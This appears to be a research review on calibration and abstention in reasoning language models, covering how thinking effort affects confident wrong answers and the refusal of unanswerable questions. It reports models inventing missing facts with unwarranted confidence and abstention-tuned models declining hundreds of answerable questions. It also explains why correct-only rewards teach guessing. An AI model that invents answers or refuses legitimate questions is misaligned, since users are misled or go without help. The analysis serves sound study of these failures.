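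*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) makes the stronger claim that extended reasoning damages calibration. Nel asked five models about 300 events from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst ECE, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. However, the prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, although 60% of the events didn't happen. It probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%. That 15-point overconfidence is substantial, but far less than the published ECE suggests. The study also had no matched pairs.

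Newer models are still overconfident about obscure facts. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of local cultural knowledge, reports that most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had the smallest average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE), 0.341, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model overall, had 0.391. A gap of 34 points would mislead most users, though *MSQA* calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable.

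A model's hidden states may contain better information about its uncertainty than its stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-14B stated its confidence in answers to factual questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.178 on the kind of questions later used for training and 0.542 on other kinds. But a probe that read a reasoning model's hidden states just before the model answered gave well-calibrated estimates. Training Qwen3-14B to state such estimates reduced the errors to 0.024 and 0.113.

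Part of the gap may arise because a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes experiments in which models stated their confidence and could later either commit to an answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, in reasoning models as much as in others. If so, a model that has learned to answer nearly every question would also tend to state high confidence, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

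## What happens to accuracy and confidence when a model thinks longer?

On factual questions, a few hundred tokens of thinking often help a model considerably, while thousands more mostly make it more likely to answer. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 mixes the effects of training and thinking time, because the models differ in both their parameters and how long they think. To isolate the effect of thinking time, researchers use one trained model and change only how much it writes before it answers.

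*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, and Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models have neither, so the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop thinking, up to twelve times.

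The team asked the models 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES, without web access. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble search queries, and the FRAMES questions each require several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The team told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions under that instruction, so the team removed it for those two models.

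### More effort, more answers

Extra thinking rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but gained nothing more at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budget had cut off their reasoning.

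Wrong answers often became more common. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, they rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. They fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at one level of effort but not at another. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini thought longer, 93% of the wrong answers it no longer gave became "I don't know" and 7% became right answers. So longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, and the direction of the change differed between models.

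GPT-5 answered roughly eleven more SimpleQA questions per hundred at high effort than at low effort, for a net gain of about two right answers. The step from o1 to o3 had a similar effect on the same test. At low effort, GPT-5 got 41% of the questions right and 15% wrong. At high effort, it got about 24% wrong and about 43% right. Zhao and colleagues don't state the 43%, but it is implied by the F-score they report, around 52%, which combines right, wrong and declined answers. Under AA-Omniscience's rule, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the higher effort would have lowered GPT-5's score from about 27 to about 20.

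The team also sampled up to 15 responses per question from five models and took the most common answer. Accuracy again barely moved for most of them, but unlike longer thinking, this method made wrong answers rarer in every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the reduction came from abstention. This may be because a model that lacks a fact guesses differently each time, which splits the vote so that "I don't know" can win.

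### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how a longer chain of thought can turn a refusal into a wrong answer. The model was asked what year AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, had honoured a particular man. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it kept going and wrote that the year was "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned that one could check the man's CV and that AAAI's website had a list of fellows, but it could open neither. By the end it had written "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer, which was wrong.

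Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. A language model could easily do something similar because it predicts each token from all the text so far. Once "2005" is in the chain, sentences that fit 2005 become more likely, and those sentences make 2005 look better supported.

Their quantitative evidence is weaker than the example. When gpt-oss-20b ended with a wrong answer on SimpleQA, that answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. They take this to mean that wrong answers appear earlier with extended reasoning. But the high-effort chains were over eight times as long. If that ratio also holds for the chains that ended in wrong answers, the wrong answer actually appeared later at high effort, after about three times as many tokens. They also found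 that wrong answers recurred more often in longer chains, but we would expect that of almost anything a model is writing about.

In one Gemini 2.5 Flash example, a short thinking budget prevented an error simply by interrupting the model. Asked for the amount of a bail bond set in 2006, the model ran out of budget at 256 tokens while still planning how to find the figure, and replied that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished thinking, wrote that it seemed to be "getting confirmation" although it had no search tool, and gave a wrong amount.

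*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured confidence before and after reasoning in tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hallucinated answers had the highest confidence of any kind of failure at both points, but their average fell from 0.837 before reasoning to 0.758 after. Most of the overconfidence was present before the reasoning began. Models do become more confident in some guesses as they write, as in the 2005 example, but most confident errors don't seem to arise this way.

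### Does calibration drift as reasoning gets longer?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) claims that reasoning beyond some point makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. The paper proposes that a model commits to a hypothesis at the outset and then generates text consistent with it, which raises its confidence without changing its chance of being right. If so, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, should fall at first as reasoning corrects superficial mistakes, then rise.

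The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small conventional model, and 47 trick questions on topics such as counting, probability and syllogisms. Four prompts varied how much the model reasoned: answer directly, write two or three sentences, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check the work. A follow-up prompt then asked for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the table, average confidence is the sum of the published accuracy and overconfidence.

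| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs rise and then fall, which doesn't fit the prediction. They also can't be correct if they describe the same answers as the other columns. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in ECE, so it can never be smaller than overconfidence. A model that is overconfident by 0.493 must have an ECE of at least 0.493, which is more than ten times the ECE reported in the first row.

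Overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, the opposite of what drift would produce. Confidence stayed between 95% and 99%, so nearly all of the change came from accuracy, which rose 28 points. That rise is hard to reconcile with a model that can't abandon its first hypothesis. Medium reasoning did worse than light, but 47 questions are too few to conclude much from that. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable, and as Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge, a model may be less likely to produce a usable number when it is uncertain. They tested a larger Llama model only without reasoning. The study states its hypothesis reasonably well but provides almost no evidence for it.

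### Why answer probability inflates

The evidence is much better for answer probability. Suppose that a model's chains of thought conclude "2" in 60% of attempts and "3" in the other 40%, and that after each chain the model repeats the chain's conclusion with probability 0.99. Its overall chance of answering "2" averages over all the chains $r$ that it might write in response to the question $x$:

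$$P(\text{"2"} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{"2"} \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.60$$

After a single chain, the answer probability $P(\text{"2"} \mid x, r)$ is 0.99, or "3" has a probability of 0.99 if the chain went the other way. The uncertainty is about which chain the model writes, and that is already settled by the time it writes the answer. Sampling several chains recovers the 60%.

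In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning and test it on models that answer questions about images. They ran four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, on four datasets. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog, OK-VQA requires outside knowledge, and MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista require multi-step reasoning. To measure agreement, they drew ten responses per question. To measure self-reported confidence, they asked the model whether it was confident and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The table shows the ECE of each measure, averaged over the four models.

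| ECE, without → with reasoning | Answer probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| OK-VQA | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.38 |
| MathVista | 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

Reasoning made answer probability less well calibrated in 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, but made agreement better calibrated in all 16. Self-reported confidence became better calibrated for all four models on both reasoning tests and worse for all four on OK-VQA. This resembles the split between mathematics and obscure facts in text-only models. Part of the decline on OK-VQA is due to accuracy, which fell for every model when it reasoned.

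Welch and colleagues also measured how well each kind of confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, using a score on which 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. They compared the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with its ordinary counterpart on MathVista. Accuracy rose from 64% for the ordinary model to 80% for the reasoning model, but the ranking score for answer probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01, so answer probability no longer helped identify wrong answers. The score for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

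If stating the answer in the chain lowers the ranking score, hiding the answer should raise it again. The team took 3,900 OK-VQA responses from Qwen3-VL-8B in which the chain mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. This raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model scored without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answer helped far less, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. A worked solution can imply its answer without stating it, so masking the stated answer probably leaves other clues in place.

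Longer reasoning doesn't by itself inflate confidence. Across the models that Welch and colleagues prompted to reason, longer chains went with lower confidence on every measure, presumably because models write more about harder questions. These were fairly small open models working with images, but the argument doesn't depend on images. Answer probability can still be useful after reasoning, since Damani and colleagues found that it ranked a text model's answers better than the model's stated confidence did. Agreement between repeated answers is a safer measure, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, and its ECE of 0.38 on MMMU-Pro-Vision is still poor.

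### Thinking as a way to remember

A model that has never learned a fact cannot think its way to it. Zhao and colleagues express this with a standard result from information theory. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its response after any amount of thinking without outside sources. The response depends on the truth only through the model, so the information that it carries about the truth, $I(A; \hat{R} \mid c)$, cannot exceed what the model contains, $I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, it follows that

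$$P(\hat{R} \neq A \mid c) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that never appeared in training, $m$ is 365 and the information is zero, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would fail 99.7% of the time. It also doesn't measure how often models have no information about a fact. If a model has stored the fact but can't readily recall it, thinking may well help.

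In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate these cases. They counted a fact as stored if a model, without thinking, could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that fact. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

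GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking and 11–12% with it. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 11 on those from popular pages, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions, compared with 12 on direct ones.

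The study shows that thinking can help a model answer even a simple question with no steps to work through. But Wikipedia facts are a favourable case, and because the study scored only answers that were clearly right or wrong, it doesn't show whether thinking also made the models guess more.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the model was evidently using the extra tokens for further computation. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

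Related facts also help the model answer correctly. Without reasoning, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. The effect was clearest when they allowed up to 100 attempts per question and counted a success if any attempt was right, which suggests that reasoning helps the model recall some facts it would otherwise almost never produce.

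The risk is that the model invents the related facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of chains whose facts were all correct led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing at least one false statement. Hard questions produce both false statements and wrong answers, so Yu and colleagues also compared chains for the same question. The gap was then much smaller, and some of it may be noise, because some comparisons used as few as ten chains of a kind. They add that they had not inserted the false statements experimentally, so something else about those chains could explain the wrong answers.

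Models may not use this ability as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step improved its recall by about one point on two trivia tests. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, where the model presumably already reasons as well as it can.

### When longer thinking helps

The recall studies mostly compare thinking with no thinking, while the effort studies compare some thinking with more. This difference may explain why these results look inconsistent with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with no thinking, and the table gives their SimpleQA results without thinking and with a small amount, between about 190 and 620 tokens on average.

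| Without → with a little thinking | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 92% → 91% |

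With longer thinking, GPT-5 doubled its right answers and gave fewer wrong ones. The small Qwen models recalled no more facts, probably because they had few to recall, but they declined to answer far more often. Gemini answered many more questions, and about the same share of its answers were wrong. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65%. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 82% to 41% with a little thinking, but climbed back above 55% at high effort.

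Results by effort level for later models are mixed and depend on the task. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 produced 20 references for each of 1,000 papers at low effort and again at high effort. More of the high-effort references matched real publications, though a real reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

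*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the Brier score for the GPT-5 family's stated confidence improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the improvement may not reflect better calibration.

Two studies that asked models for a range likely to contain an unknown number reached different results. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts and found that more reasoning effort generally produced better-calibrated ranges. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that more effort made the ranges wider but, on average across models, no better calibrated. This may be because the ranges were centered too far from the true values. On health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%, and a somewhat wider range around 18% will often still miss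 the true value.

Longer thinking helps more reliably when the model can bring in new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set that requires hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more effort raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, more effort led it to write nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but it got no more questions right and gave wrong answers to over 10% more of them.

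## Do reasoning models recognise questions they cannot answer?

Reasoning models often fail to recognise questions they cannot answer, and in most direct comparisons they decline fewer such questions than similar models without reasoning training. Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, even if a model doesn't know it. Other questions are ones nobody could answer from the information available, and a model can get these wrong however much it knows.

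*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of three common kinds of unanswerable question. One kind is about things nobody knows yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Another leaves out necessary information, as when an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A third has a false premise, such as a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

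Missing information is easiest to study in mathematics, where a researcher can delete one number and check that the problem no longer has a single answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses a competition problem in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard, then erases one. The remaining numbers average 602/17, or about 35.4, and the task is to find the erased number.

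If there were $n$ numbers at first, the average of the rest, 602/17, must lie between $n/2$ and $n/2 + 1$, so $n$ is 69 or 70. The remaining $n - 1$ numbers have a whole-number sum, so $n - 1$ must be a multiple of 17, which leaves only $n = 69$. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415, and the remaining 68 add up to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the missing number is 7.

If the words "beginning with 1" are deleted, the old solution still fits, but so does a list from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, since those eighteen numbers add up to 639 and 639 − 37 = 602. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were eighteen numbers, which nothing in the problem implies, and answered 37. A copy trained partly on unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

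### How far abstention falls

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. Besides the three kinds above, it includes subjective questions, unclear ones, and ones whose answers have changed since the models' training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

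For two reasoning models, the team also tested the ordinary model that the developers had started from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average, or about a third of its starting level. It also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. To test these subjects, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from three well-known exams and removed everything before the final question. They also used UMWP, an existing set of unanswerable word problems. On two of the mathematics sets, Llama 3.3 already got over 97% of the answerable problems right, so reasoning training could barely improve its accuracy, but the training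 still lowered abstention.

These pairs provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned to reason by distillation. Successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 provide more direct evidence. Preference training raised abstention by 10 points in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered it from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to the 69% for GPT-4o, a conventional model.

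Here too, the result depends on which model is used for comparison. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 49% of the questions, about as often as the distilled model. Distillation may therefore have undone only what instruction tuning had taught Llama about abstaining. This would help explain why Li and colleagues, who compared Qwen models with their base versions on the same benchmark, found that SFT on long solutions improved abstention.

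Part of the drop may also come from how the team ran the reasoning models. After each chain of thought, they inserted "Final Answer:", a cue for a definite reply that the ordinary models did not receive.

A system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question, can recover some of the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or mistaken. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, with few additional unnecessary refusals. The researchers consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

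### Doubts that don't reach the answer

When the judge read the chains of thought as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty. Some of these expressions are probably habitual, since the judge also found more "abstentions" on answerable questions when it read the chains, particularly for s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

In other cases the model's chain of thought clearly identified the flaw. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall when it was 3 metres above the ground. The context had been removed, so the question gave neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing and suggested that the original exam question might have specified 5 metres. It tried several lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and then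 answered $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second with no caveat. The model seems to have treated the exam question as one that must have an answer, which was presumably true of nearly all its training problems.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general pattern. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 284 unanswerable problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), the dataset that Shi and colleagues built. They instructed the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

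Many of the failures were unfinished answers rather than hallucinations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the problems, invented the missing information on 28%, and ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion on the other 55%. One invented solution included a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Running out of tokens wastes time and money, but it misleads the user less than invented information does.

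Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaw by interrupting chains that had ended in failure and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that never finished, the model could give a correct "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The models could also usually explain why a problem was unanswerable, but they were told that it was when they were asked to explain.

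Probes that read the models' hidden states avoid this difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end they classified more than 80% of problems correctly for most models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hidden states also reflect the text a model has just written, so the probes may partly be detecting doubts already stated in the written reasoning.

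The team then used the probes to intervene. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a warning against guessing and gave the model a chance to stop. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 points. When the system cut reasoning chains short without the warning, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17% with no intervention.

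The probe-based method may not work as well in other settings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a prompt that already told the model to stop once it noticed missing information. The abstention rate was 79% with or without the probes, and with them the model declined a third of the questions it should have answered.

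### Adding unanswerable problems to training

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning more directly by comparing four models before and after it. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the ordinary version of the training, every problem had an answer, and only that answer earned a reward.

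All four models became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. On UMWP, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The measure counts only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so an answer that explained in other words what was missing would not count as a refusal.

In a second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models after ordinary training with those after the mixed training. SelfAware contains unanswerable questions about the world, such as where all the aliens are. The last column shows the average across five mathematics tests.

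| Ordinary → mixed training | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SUM | Refusals, SelfAware | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

Both versions used the same starting models and algorithm, and most of the same problems. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily suppress abstention, and its effect depends on what is rewarded. The ordinary version never rewarded a refusal but occasionally rewarded a guess, which is the core of the argument that such rewards teach guessing.

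The experiment supports that argument but doesn't prove it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The mixed training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on UMWP far above their original 30%, so it must have taught the model something new. The training also both exposed the models to unanswerable problems and rewarded them for refusing to answer, and these two changes are hard to separate. If refusals earned no reward, every response to an unanswerable problem would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

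Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable barely changed the smallest model's behaviour, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. It almost never refused at first, so it may have needed more chances to be rewarded for doing so. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. When half of the problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy in mathematics was about 25%, compared with 36% when none were.

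Shi and colleagues interpret the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since the models had been trained only on mathematics. But the team tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except mathematics would also have scored close to 100%. The training problems were also written by a language model, o3-mini, which altered solvable problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% to have been altered correctly. The rest may have rewarded models for refusing problems they could have solved.

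### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing, and compared six of them with instruction-tuned versions. Every reasoning model was worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned models as a group were better at declining. The team attributes the difference to reasoning training. However, the gap between answering and declining also widens when training improves a model's answers, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model abstains less.

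The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, even though they typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the chain. By contrast, 83 people who took a small version of the test spent about equally long on both kinds. Tsvilodub and colleagues concluded that the rest of the chain was wasted effort and might even be talking the models out of abstaining. They designed a reward to discourage it:

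$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the chain, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, there is no penalty. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It scores 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40 and 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12.

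The team trained four small reasoning models with this reward and reported that abstention rose by an average of 14.7% and chains of thought became 44% shorter. They also trained copies with two simpler rewards. The next table gives results on AbstentionBench questions for the three models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Reward | Abstention, subjective and false-premise questions | Abstention, other questions | Accuracy, subjective and false-premise sets | Accuracy, other sets |
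|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| Efficient reasoning | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

Abstention rose most with the simpler rewards, so the penalty for unnecessary reasoning can't be the main reason for the gain. All three reward functions rewarded justified abstention, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, this was probably enough to make the models decline more often. The penalty seems instead to have shortened the reasoning chains and preserved accuracy on answerable questions.

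### What caution costs

A fair test of abstention must also include questions that a model should answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the update history of the video game Minecraft to test both, with 300 questions about features documented after March 2025 and 700 about older ones. The models could consult an archived copy of the game's wiki from before that date, so they should have said that they lacked information about the newer features.

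In this test, a model can abstain, invent an answer or deny that the thing in the question exists. For example, a player asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but copper horse armour wasn't on the wiki before the cut-off. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because a model with old information can't rule out a later addition.

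Of the 27 models tested, 13 let users switch thinking on and off. Without access to the wiki, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of the 13 and raised it in none. The average change was −14 points. Thinking thus made the models less likely to admit uncertainty, but most of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise, and counting those as abstentions changes the result. When the models could see wiki passages, the effect varied. Thinking raised correct abstention from 35% to 63% for Qwen3 8B and lowered it from 83% to 65% for Gemma 4 31B.

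The passages alone raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56%. Letting the models request further searches then lowered it to 46% and hardly affected the accuracy of their answers. For example, GPT-OSS 120B at first declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but answered it after another search returned a passage about Magma Cubes, which it used for its answer. More searching reduced wrong answers when Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, but in that test the documents contained the information needed to answer.

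One remedy is to train models to abstain, and several developers have done so. With wiki passages available, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the 300 unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version fine-tuned for abstention, did so on 89.3%, or about 160 more questions. But it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable questions, declining nearly 400. Some of those refusals were reasonable, since the search failed to return the relevant passage about 9% of the time. Two other models fine-tuned for abstention also became more cautious and gave fewer useful answers.

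Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on what users ask. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. With thinking on, the figures were 73.7% and 96.0%. Let $u$ be the share of users' questions that are unanswerable, and suppose that an unneeded refusal is as bad as a failure to abstain. The more cautious setting is then better only if

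$$14.0\,u > 17.3\,(1-u),$$

which requires more than 55% of the questions to be unanswerable. If a failure to abstain were ten times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, 11% would be enough.

The tradeoff between abstaining on unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones is also much smaller for some models than for others. With thinking off, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues had used Gemma to screen the questions, which may have given it an advantage. But Llama 3.3 70B, which did not screen the questions and had no reasoning training, abstained on 74% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 97% of the answerable ones.

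## Why would rewarding only correct answers teach a model to guess?

Rewarding only correct answers favours guessing because a guess is sometimes right, whereas "I don't know" is never rewarded. Applying this argument to a real reasoning model requires several further assumptions.

Suppose that a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never does worse. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Guessing then beats abstaining only if

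$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

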